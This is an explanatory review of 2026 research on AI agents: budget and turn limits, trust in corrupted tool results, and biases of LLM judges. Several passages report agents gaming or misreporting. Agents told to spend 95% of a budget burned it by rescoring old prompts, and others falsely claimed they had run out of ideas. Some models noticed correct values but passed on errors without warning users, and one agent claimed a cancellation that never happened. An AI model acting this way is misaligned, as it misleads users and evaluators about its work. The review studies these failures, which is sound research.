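An agent that is told its budget may still have to work out how many calls it has left. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses two kinds of prompt. One gives the number of tool calls left, and the other gives the total budget, the price of a call and the number of calls made so far. With a budget of $10,000, a price of $100 and 40 calls made, the model has to calculate that it can afford 60 more.

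A countdown also repeats the turn limit, and the repetition itself may matter. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested repetition with a different kind of warning. Agents could read records and then travel back in time once to change a fact, but they couldn't change anything they had already read, so reading some records was harmful. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of the harmful reads by Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same reminder on every record prevented most of them. Agents may forget a turn limit in the same way, but Zhang didn't test that.

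### Predicting the remaining budget

Knowing the limit only helps if the agent can judge whether the task will fit within it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The agents had to predict how many tokens they still needed or, in the warehouse, how much money, time and storage space.

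The agent first did each task with no budget imposed. The researchers then replayed the record up to each turn, added the amount used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model gave a lower and an upper bound, or declared the task impossible. For runs that eventually succeeded, an interval from $L$ to $U$ scored

$$S = \mathbf{1}[L \le R \le U]\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{U-L}{R}\right),$$

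where $R$ is the amount the agent really went on to use. Suppose it used 2,000 more tokens. A prediction of 1,500 to 2,500 scores 0.5, and a prediction of 1,900 to 2,100 scores 0.9. A prediction of 500 to 1,500 scores nothing, and neither does "impossible".

The agents that succeeded most often did not always make the best predictions. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its intervals contained the true value less often (23.1% against 36.5%). Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness. They give this figure for both the accuracy of the intervals and predictions of whether the task would succeed.

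Across the 15 combinations of model and environment for which the paper lists a success rate, the correlation is closer to 0.45 for either measure. Most of it comes from Qwen3-235B, which did badly at both the tasks and the predictions. Among the other four models, the correlation between success and interval accuracy is about zero. These figures are imprecise because there are so few data points, but they support the paper's conclusion that a stronger agent isn't necessarily better at budgeting.

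In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions turned sharply pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a program stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. A false alarm here means that the model declared the task impossible during a run that later succeeded.

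| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would fall by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are surprisingly large for models that predict failure so late. One reason may be that the program acts on the first prediction of failure, even if the model would have predicted success again a turn later. The savings don't account for the tokens used to request a prediction on every turn, including in runs that succeed, so a developer would save less in practice.

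### A limit on questions and a request to ask fewer

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks in which a simulated user gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The study compared a "frugal" prompt, which told the agents to ask sparingly and concisely, with a prompt that stated a limit of one, two or three questions, which the program enforced.

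The researchers measured the burden on the user as well as the number of questions. An LLM judge rated how easy each question was to read, $r$, from 0 to 20, and how much it was worth asking, $v$, from 0 to 10. A question then cost

$$1 + \left(1-\frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right)$$

units of attention. A clear and useful question with $r=16$ and $v=8$ costs 1.4 units, while an unreadable and pointless one costs 3.

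| Condition | Attention saved | Task reward lost (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to ask sparingly | 16% | 2.4 |
| Limit of three questions | 36% | 2.8 |
| Limit of two | 52% | 4.0 |
| Limit of one | 73% | 7.1 |

The limit of three saved more than twice as much attention as the advice, with nearly the same loss of reward. The agents kept 86–94% of their reward under the limits, but they could earn much of the reward without asking anything. They kept only 49–80% of the reward that questions added.

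Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a hard cap reliably controls how often agents ask questions. However, the agents were both told the limit and held to it. Finding out which of the two mattered would require a condition in which agents are told a limit that isn't enforced.

The advantage also disappeared on a set of research tasks, where five models had limits of one to eight questions. On average, the limits reduced attention use by 16% and reward by 3.1 points, while the frugal prompt reduced attention use by 17% and reward by 1.0 point. The average includes generous limits that probably changed little, so a tight limit could still save more attention than the frugal prompt.

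Unlike a turn limit, this kind of limit doesn't end the run when the agent reaches it. In most of the customer-service tasks, the program stopped passing the agent's questions to the user and told the agent to continue with the information it had. If the agent kept asking, the user eventually received a message that the agent couldn't make further progress.

The right limit also depends on the model. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

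### Training agents to answer before time runs out

Developers can also train an agent to use the turn limit it is given. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdaTurn* with agents that answer questions about detailed images by zooming in on parts of them. Mini-o3, an earlier agent of this type, was trained without being told the limit. On the hardest questions in the VisualProbe benchmark, its accuracy fell from 48.0% with 32 turns to 26.5% with four. Liang and colleagues attribute such falls to "catastrophic truncation", in which the agent keeps requesting tools until the program ends the run without an answer. Some of the simulated doctors in AgentClinic also gave no diagnosis when the limit was low.

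AdaTurn's prompt includes the turn limit, which varied from 4 to 12 during training. If the agent requests a tool on its last turn, the program discards the request and sends a message that the budget has run out and the agent should give its best answer. The agent earns a reward if that answer is right, so it learns to answer from partial evidence.

| Benchmark | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | AdaTurn, 32 turns |
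|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe-Hard | 26.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% | 48.1% |
| VisualProbe-Medium | 36.7% | 47.6% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| MME-RealWorld | 50.1% | 64.0% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes at the short limit. But AdaTurn differs from Mini-o3 in several ways. It is told the limit, it was trained with different limits, and it is prompted for an answer at the end. Because guesses are sometimes right, that final prompt could account for part of the gain without any better planning. Liang and colleagues could have checked this by also prompting Mini-o3 for an answer at its fourth turn.

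Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told agents their total budget in the prompt and their remaining budget after every turn. The agents, based on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, wrote code to operate simulated apps. Even with 36 steps, the untrained models finished only 19% and 37% of tasks within budget.

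Low scores could mean that the tasks were too hard for these models. An agent that the researchers trained only to complete tasks provides better evidence that a countdown isn't enough. It was given the same countdown but used a similar number of steps whatever its budget. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included advice to combine several calls in one step but also instructions to write small chunks of code, look at extra data and verify everything. Every agent was given the countdown, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it helped.

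To teach agents to respect a budget, Lamb and colleagues compared ten reward schemes. Let $R$ be 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, $B$ the budget and $C$ the amount spent. Within budget, the three schemes below all pay $R$. They differ when the agent overspends:

- Gate pays 0.
- Gate-Neg pays −1.
- Dual pays $R - \tfrac12\min(1,\, C/B-1) - \Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is a penalty between 0 and 0.5 that grows if the agent overspends at that budget in more than 5% of runs.

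Suppose an agent with a budget of ten steps completes the task in twelve. Gate gives a reward of 0 and Gate-Neg gives −1. If $\Lambda$ is 0.3, Dual gives $1 - 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.6$. Under Gate-Neg, completing the task two steps late is worse than failing on time, which encourages caution. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets best, but their success rate within budget was on average 6.0 points below that of the best scheme at each budget. The gap was 3.3 points for Gate and 2.9 for Dual. It was 7.6 points when the researchers ended training runs at the limit, perhaps because the agents then had no steps past the limit to learn from.

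Agents trained with Gate or Dual also made more calls per step when they had fewer steps, with about 1.9 at a budget of ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 at 32. The agent trained only for success made about one call per step at every budget. A lower turn count can therefore reflect more calls per turn rather than a shorter investigation, so evaluators should count calls as well.

The agents kept these habits with budgets they had not seen and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, which used the same coding interface. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict their remaining budget, but the models kept only 17–36% of their reward on a different task. Learning to work within a budget may transfer better than learning to predict one, although the two studies measured different things.

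Larger models may get more from a countdown without extra training. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), the program shows a search agent before every step how many calls to each tool it has used and how many it has left. According to Lamb and colleagues' summary of the results, a bigger budget alone did not help, but the countdown could help large models that also used planning and checking strategies.

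### The same fifty turns, spent differently

Agents without a clear task have no obvious stopping point. In *Read and Ignore*, ten models worked in folders of public-service records, with at most 50 turns per run. One prompt was just "Do what you want." In an environmental monitoring folder, Claude Sonnet 4 read each file once and finished at turn 9. Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns, and on the last turn it reread the introductory file it had opened on the first.

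Long runs were usually unproductive. With open-ended prompts, 80% of runs reached the turn or time limit without the agent having written a file. Across all runs, agents used 27% of their turns to reread files. An explicit task didn't always solve the problem. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, DeepSeek-V3 finished in three turns, but Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its summary for all fifty turns.

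In the researchers' first rewording pilot, the agents kept broad patterns such as mostly exploring and using all their turns. The researchers then tested rewordings in all four types of public-service folder, with 320 runs by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and each model again kept its general pattern. Any files Llama wrote had generic contents such as "hello world". Qwen often wrote nothing, and the files it did write agreed with the records.

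The rates were much less stable. The share of runs in which Llama produced something ranged from 30% to 100%. In the education folder, the share of runs in which Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction was 60% with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. In the first pilot, which used no public-service records, one model's attempts to test the limits of its environment fell from about three per run to almost none. Testing a single wording might therefore show whether a model tends to continue until the turn limit, but not how often it will produce a request for help. Llama and Qwen are both small and old, so stronger models may behave differently.

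*UltraHorizon* (2025) tested models both with a choice of when to finish and with a fixed number of steps, because some models submitted too early and others too late. Only interactions with the environment count as steps, so taking notes or running calculations does not use up steps.

### Getting agents to use what they have

Some agents leave much of a large budget unused even when they know its size. In a June 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt for a poem-writing model so that the poems would please a judge with hidden preferences. It could have a limited number of poems scored while it worked. As the researchers raised this limit, the agent had more poems scored but used a smaller share of the limit.

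Two changes together roughly doubled the agent's results at every budget. One was an addition to the prompt that told the agent near-perfect results were possible and advised it to keep trying different hypotheses. The other was that whenever the agent submitted its work, the program replaced it with a new agent that received a summary and all the earlier files.

The prompt alone improved results. The agent did not request more scores, but it used about 1.3 times as many tokens at the largest budget. The sentence about what was possible seems to have mattered most, and with GPT-5.5 it raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 by itself. Like the reference weight in the reactor experiment, it showed the agent that it could do better than a mediocre result. It also revealed a fact about the task, so part of the gain may come from that hint rather than from greater effort.

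Handoffs mainly made agents continue for longer. They helped even without the new prompt, but helped more with it. Agents already used nearly all of a 1,000-score budget, but when the researchers split it among five successive agents, with 200 scores each, results still improved and the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens. The benefit therefore didn't depend on using more of the budget, and may come from starting again with a shorter conversation.

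Demanding more work was less effective. In the alien market, an instruction to make an exact number of calls had raised scores. Here, when the program told agents that the final evaluation would unlock after they had used 95% of their budget, they used up the rest by rescoring existing prompts in very large batches. When it instead told them to work harder after every submission, the agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually claimed they had run out of ideas and stopped requesting scores. On average, these agents had more than half of their budget left.

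## Answers and justifications that do not match

An agent can give a correct answer with a bad justification, or the reverse. The table shows the four combinations of answer and justification for the Marle Bridge, which opened in 1932. The encyclopedia correctly says that work began in 1930 and took two years, except in the case with the faulty entry.

| | Supported justification | Unsupported justification |
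|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "1932, because work began in 1930 and took two years" | "1932, because work began in 1929 and took three years" |
| Wrong answer | "1933, because work began in 1930 and took three years", based on a faulty encyclopedia entry | "1933, because work began in 1930 and took two years" |

An agent that gives the right answer with an unsupported justification was lucky or already knew the answer, and it may fail on the next question. If the answer is wrong but the justification is supported, the agent reasoned properly from bad evidence and needs better sources or a reason to doubt the ones it has. Researchers have judged answers and reasoning separately for some time. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) labelled each response for whether the answer was right and for where the first logical mistake occurred.

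### Flawed steps behind right answers

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) measures how often three small open models reach right answers through flawed reasoning. It covers 10,734 responses from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B to school mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several articles. The study calls the models agents, but they had no tools and only wrote out numbered steps.

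In one example, a model has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right, but only because two mistakes cancel out. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16.

LLM judges gave each step a score $s_j$ of 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. The score for a response with $n$ steps is the average,

$$\text{RIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j,$$

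and Advani counted the reasoning as flawed if this "Reasoning Integrity Score" was below 0.8. By this standard, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral's right answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's.

The paper calls this reasoning "fundamentally flawed", which is too strong. A four-step solution with two partly flawed steps fails with an average score of 0.75, while a five-step solution with one completely wrong step passes with 0.8. The average also doesn't reflect whether the answer depended on the bad step. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that in the traces of models trained to reason at length, most erroneous steps were not used to derive the final answer.

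To check the scoring, Advani had three judges score the same 500 steps and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which compares the judges' observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

The judges' kappa was 0.657, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If they would have agreed on 60% of steps by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.657 means they agreed on about 86%. That is fairly good, but language models can share blind spots, and the paper doesn't compare the scores with human ones.

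The paper's appendix gives a more serious reason to doubt the 50–69% figure. The judge prompt printed there allows only a yes or no answer on whether a "Context" fully supports the step. If the context was a reference solution, the judges may have rejected correct steps that took a different route, which would make the figure too high. The appendix also names different judge models from the main text.

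In *ReTraceQA* (2025), human experts found a lower rate among small models answering commonsense questions. The models gave a right answer with flawed reasoning in 14–24% of all cases, which would be 20–34% of the right answers for a model that is right 70% of the time. But *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports a much higher rate for fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, 71.5% of responses had a right answer with wrong steps, and 22.6% had both right.

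The rate depends on the task, the model and how strict the grader is. These models are all small, so the percentages are not good estimates for frontier models.

### Self-critique and supplied evidence

Advani also tested whether three prompt changes improved the reasoning. The first added the line "After solving, review your reasoning for any flaws." The second told the model to verify each step before proceeding. The third supplied text relevant to the question, as a system that retrieves documents would.

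The paper reports the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{x}_{\text{plain}}}{s}.$$

If the standard deviation were 0.25, a d of 0.93 would mean the average reasoning score rose by about 0.23, and a d of −0.14 would mean it fell by 0.035.

Supplied text improved reasoning, with d between 0.51 and 0.93 on questions that combine facts and between 0.23 and 0.43 in mathematics. It made almost no difference on the science questions. Advani reports that self-critique was harmful, with effects from −0.14 to −0.33. The average over all conditions was −0.14, so self-critique must have done less harm, or even helped, in some of them. The instruction to verify each step had an average effect of −0.15.

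The paper doesn't report how any of these changes affected accuracy. Self-critique may have made the written steps worse without changing many answers, or it may have lowered accuracy too.

The benefit of retrieval is also less impressive than it looks. According to the appendix, the supplied text consisted of steps from the reference solution for mathematics and science questions, and of the sentences containing the answer for the other questions. Advani acknowledges that this is a best case. If the judges checked a model's steps against the same text, the model could also have raised its score by copying that text.

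Advani attributes the harm from self-critique to "pseudo-reflection", in which a small model writes what looks like a review but adds new mistakes. The evidence is that calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1% of flawed steps, while the shares of invented facts and logical leaps rose. But the three shares add up to 100%, so the other two would have risen even if the only change had been fewer calculation errors.

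The scoring could also have penalised a successful review, because a mistaken step lowers the average even if the model later corrects it. The models may also have been unable to find their mistakes. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* showed that models of the time were poor at locating an error but could often fix it once they knew where it was. Advani cautions that self-critique may work better in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

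### Wrong answers from corrupted tools

Agents with tools can also go wrong by trusting bad evidence. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools whose results they had secretly altered. For web search, a language model rewrote the results for 418 factual questions to include a wrong answer. For document summaries, a second model gave the agent a summary containing a false claim. For arithmetic, a program ran the agent's code but multiplied every number in the output by a factor to make it wrong.

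The adoption rate is the share of runs with wrong tool output in which the agent put that wrong content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

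Agents adopted 68.0% of plausible errors, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They adopted 36.9% of invented names and absurd numbers, and 12.6% of unrelated answers, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor.

Adopting a search result is often reasonable, since a model's training data may not include who holds an office this month. The override rate, which measures how often models abandon a correct answer after receiving altered search results, is better evidence of a problem. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered results.

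Search runs had a limit of ten turns, after which the program asked for a final answer, while runs with the other two tools had a limit of 50. Yang and colleagues did not vary these limits, but more turns would probably not have helped the search agents. Every altered set of search results contained the same wrong answer, and the researchers removed any result that still gave the right one, so further searching would only have found more support for the error.

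Some agents mentioned the correct answer and still passed on the error. Qwen3-30B-Think adopted an altered number in 355 code runs. It mentioned the correct value in its reasoning in 73% of them, but it didn't warn the user in any. Qwen3-235B-Think mentioned the correct value in 64% of such runs and gave a warning in 7%. In web search, the two models mentioned the right answer in 18% and 29%, respectively, of the runs in which they adopted a wrong one.

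The tool results support these final answers, but a user who reads only the answer can't see the doubts expressed in the model's reasoning. For GPT and Gemini models, Yang and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning. These rarely contained the correct value, though the full reasoning may have contained it.

The instruction to use the tool may have contributed to the models' adoption of altered numbers. The prompt for the arithmetic tasks included "Use the tool to solve the problem", and six models adopted 40.2% of the altered numbers on average. When the user's message stated the same numbers, the models adopted 1.8%. The two versions also differed in whether the agent could call a tool, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording alone.

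### Instructions to verify tool results

Yang and colleagues tested several added instructions on the same six models. Under the "verify" instruction, the agent was to make one substantially different check if a result conflicted with its prior knowledge. In search, this was another query to find independent evidence against the result. Under the "compare" instruction, the agent was to compare the result with its prior knowledge before answering.

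| Tool | Measure | Plain prompt | Verify | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Adoption of errors | 75.4% | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| Web search | Accuracy with correct results | 94.2% | 94.2% | 90.9% |
| Document summaries | Adoption of errors | 39.0% | 35.2% | 29.3% |
| Document summaries | Accuracy with correct results | 68.1% | 69.9% | 63.7% |
| Code execution | Adoption of errors | 40.2% | 30.4% | 31.2% |
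| Code execution | Accuracy with correct results | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The verification instruction reduced adoption with all three tools and barely lowered accuracy. The paper doesn't report whether agents made more calls with this instruction, so it's less clear what they did differently. With the plain prompt, agents often made more calls when the results were wrong than when they were right, especially in arithmetic, so some of them were probably already checking.

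The experiment also limited what a check could reveal. Repeating a search returned the same error, and asking for another summary returned the same text. But in arithmetic, an agent could expose the fault by running a sum whose answer it already knew. If the hidden factor were 1.5, the code for 2 + 2 would print 6. This may be why verification helped most in arithmetic, although the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell by 29 points, while Gemma-4-31B's hardly changed.

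The compare instruction seems to have made Qwen3-30B search less often. The model received an altered result on about 378 of the 418 questions with the plain prompt, but on only 204 with the compare instruction. When the search results were correct, its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5% with the instruction, as one would expect if the model often answered from memory. Like the wordings in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, this instruction changed what evidence the agent had.

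These results don't contradict Advani's, even though verification helped in one study and hurt in the other. Advani's models could only reread their own work, while these agents could run another calculation or search. The instruction also applied only when the agent saw a conflict. The studies measured different things too, since Yang and colleagues scored the final answers, not the steps.

On 90 of the questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible errors in the altered search results. The researchers didn't test the verify instruction on these four, so its benefit is established only for smaller models.

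### The right value, computed but not used

An agent can also have good evidence and fail to use it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions that require PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. After each simulation, the agent received either the program's report or a table of contents from which it had to choose sections to open.

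GPT-5.1 was 11.3 percentage points less accurate when it had to open the report, and GPT-5.2 was 7.9 points less accurate. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point.

The three GPT models didn't open the report in 42–60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models mostly read a second file instead, which contains values the agent asked PHREEQC to write. Both files contain the same result, but the second file gives more digits.

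In one question about acidity, the options included 2.750 and 2.751, and the report gave the answer as 2.751. GPT-5.1 read the correct value, 2.75065, in its own file but then chose 2.750 because it cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, which let Zhang and colleagues find the failing step without an LLM judge. They reran all 11,007 simulations that the agents had started and searched every tool result the agents had received. For each run on the 137 numerical questions, they checked three things:

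- Build: did any of the agent's simulations produce the right value?
- Exposure: if so, did the agent see that value?
- Closure: if it saw the value, did it choose the right option?

If $p$, $s$ and $c$ are the shares of runs that pass each check, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,s\,c + u,$$

where $u$ is the share of runs with a right answer even though the agent never saw the right value.

| Model | How it received the report | Build | Exposure | Closure |
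|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Directly | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Had to open it | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Directly | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Had to open it | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Directly | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Had to open it | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

For GPT-5.2, the product $psc$ falls from about 0.60 to 0.47. The model computed the right value almost as often, but it saw that value less often and less often used it after seeing it. The automatic labels can be wrong if the right number appears on a line about something else. Researchers who read 58 runs by hand agreed with the automatic label in 52.

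When GPT-5.4 had to open the report, it computed the right value more often, but it sometimes saw the value and still answered wrongly. These effects roughly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have found no clear change.

The term $u$ counts correct answers without support. In 5–31% of the correct numerical answers by Claude and GPT models, depending on the set of runs, the agent had never seen the right value. It had usually guessed or picked the nearest option. These models are far more capable than the ones Advani tested, so this kind of mismatch is not limited to small models.

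The multiple-choice format makes correct answers with faulty justifications more likely. *ReasoningFlow* similarly suggests that a fixed set of options makes it easier to be right despite an error. An experienced PHREEQC user took 75 of the questions with an extra option to abstain, and got 60 right and only 2 wrong, abstaining on the other 13.

### Whether the tool descriptions caused the difference

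The tool descriptions also differed between the two conditions. Agents that received the report directly were instructed to read files only if they needed something more, while agents that had to open the report were instructed to use the file reader to inspect the results. Zhang and colleagues caution that this wording may have caused part of the difference in what the agents read.

They therefore ran a stricter comparison with GPT-5.2. They stopped its earlier runs at the first successful simulation and continued each one twice, once giving the agent the report directly and once making it open the report itself. Both continuations used the same system prompt and files, and the agent could no longer run simulations. Its accuracy was 71.2% when it received the report directly and 61.8% when it had to open it. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 4.6 to 14.5 points, so the tool descriptions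 can't fully explain it.

The researchers then tried two instructions. One named the report as the authoritative source and told the agent not to answer from its own files. The other explained how to round and told the agent not to cut off digits.

| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Skipped the report | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| How to round | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
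| Which file to use | 0.0% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

The rounding instruction addressed the visible mistake, but GPT-5.2 still chose the wrong option in 17 of the 25 runs where cutting off digits led to one. Naming the file fixed the problem because the report already gives the value in the form the options use. Naming the file also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%.

The accuracy gain for GPT-5.2 is less certain because the model was run only once without an instruction, and earlier runs had scored between 56% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one wording of each instruction and left the GPT models' reasoning effort at its default. A newer model that reasons at length might round correctly or open the report without being told.

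## How stated justifications are scored

Suppose the agent in the Marle Bridge example searches the encyclopedia, never opens the newspaper archive, and gives this answer: "1932. Work began in 1930 and took two years, and a newspaper report from May 1932 describes the opening ceremony." The year is right and the encyclopedia supports the first two reasons, but nothing the agent read supports the last one.

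An evaluator can ask another model to judge this justification, compare it with the record of tool calls, test whether it correctly predicts other answers, or change the evidence and run the agent again. These methods detect different faults, and this answer would probably pass some of them.

### An LLM judge with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "the evidence supports every reason" and "the reasons lead to the answer". An LLM judge scores each criterion after reading the rubric, the question and either the agent's final answer or the whole trajectory. A judge that reads only the final answer will probably give the bridge answer full marks, because the reasons fit the year and nothing in the text shows that the agent skipped the archive.

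*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much such a judge misses. The test used a scripted agent that always followed the correct procedure at a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi inserted one fault at a time into the agent's runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and gave the judges 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

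A judge running on Qwen2.5-14B read only the request and the reply, and flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the kind. But it can't have detected any of them, because it read exactly the same text as in the clean runs, and it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the false alarms:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(\text{faulty}_i) - f(\text{clean}_i)\right]$$

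Here $f$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't, and $\text{clean}_i$ is the same run before Mohammadi inserted the fault. A judge that flags every run catches every fault but has a $\Delta$ of zero. A smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, came close, flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

| What the judge does | Kind of fault | Faults flagged | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the request and reply | Hidden from the reply | 34–76% | 0 |
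| Reads only the request and reply | Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 0.16 |
| Checks every step | Hidden from the reply | 100% | 1.00 |
| Checks every step | Invented promise in the reply | 18% | 0.18 |

The step-checking judge flagged none of the clean runs, but it also rarely flagged replies that contained an invented promise. In one run, the agent wrote that it had cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge checked all six steps, marked them correct and passed the run. Of the four invented sentences, it always flagged one, an apology with a voucher, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

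The newspaper report in the bridge answer is a fault of this kind. A judge that checks the agent's steps would find a sensible search and might never compare the last reason with the record. The judge's instructions matter as well as the material it sees. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its $\Delta$ for hidden faults fell to 0.69. A rubric for justifications should probably require the judge to look for each claim in the tool results, though Mohammadi didn't test this as a separate check.

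Faults in real runs may also be harder to catch than inserted ones. A program found that Qwen2.5-14B, acting as the agent, had stopped too early in 13 of 60 runs. The step-checking judge flagged only six of these, although it had flagged 44 of 50 inserted early stops.

### Length and confident wording

Judges also respond to features of the text unrelated to the evidence. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles about science. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because a longer summary can contain more information. When a program held the summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer one still won 57%.

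Language-model judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama model and two others preferred answers padded with filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. An evaluator therefore has to test the particular judge for this preference.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how confident wording affects the scores LLM reviewers give. Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident and a more hedged version of each of 504 conference papers, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six LLM reviewers scored each version separately, and all six favored the confident ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident version a higher score for 40% of papers and the hedged version a higher score for 6%. For 21% of papers, only the confident version scored high enough for acceptance.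 Making the English sound more or less native had no significant effect.

In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, LLM reviewers seem to have mostly penalized hedging, though the paper concludes that they reward confident rhetoric. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Heavy hedging can also weaken a paper's claims, so part of the penalty may be fair.

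An agent can be more accurate when it hedges. If the encyclopedia gives the start date as "about 1930", then "work probably began in 1930" is better supported than "work began in 1930", but a judge may give the hedged version a lower score.

### Judges that know the answer is right

A correct answer can make bad reasoning look acceptable, which *BiasScope* (2026) calls fallacy-oversight bias. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models built to evaluate reasoning detected flawed reasoning in 69.5–93.8% of cases when the answer was wrong, but in only 41.6–67.8% when the answer was right. They detected missing steps least often, in 18–49% of cases. The people in Park and colleagues' study also overlooked missing steps more often than contradictions.

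The judge prompt in *Brittlebench* (2026) removes the final answer from the model's reasoning, but the remaining text may still reveal the conclusion. The prompt also gives the judge the correct answer. The judge scored several aspects of the reasoning separately, and these scores all correlated at 0.9 or more. It may have formed a single overall impression, in which case the separate criteria added little.

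Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models can recognise a right answer with a wrong reason when asked directly. A model first had to answer a question correctly but give a false explanation. In a new prompt, the same model had to judge whether the answer was right and the reasoning wrong. If $C$ is the share of "yes" replies, the score corrected for guessing is

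$$\frac{C - 0.5}{1 - 0.5}.$$

The average over ten models was 0.58, so they replied "yes" in about 79% of cases. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. When the explanation was supposed to leave out a key step instead, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

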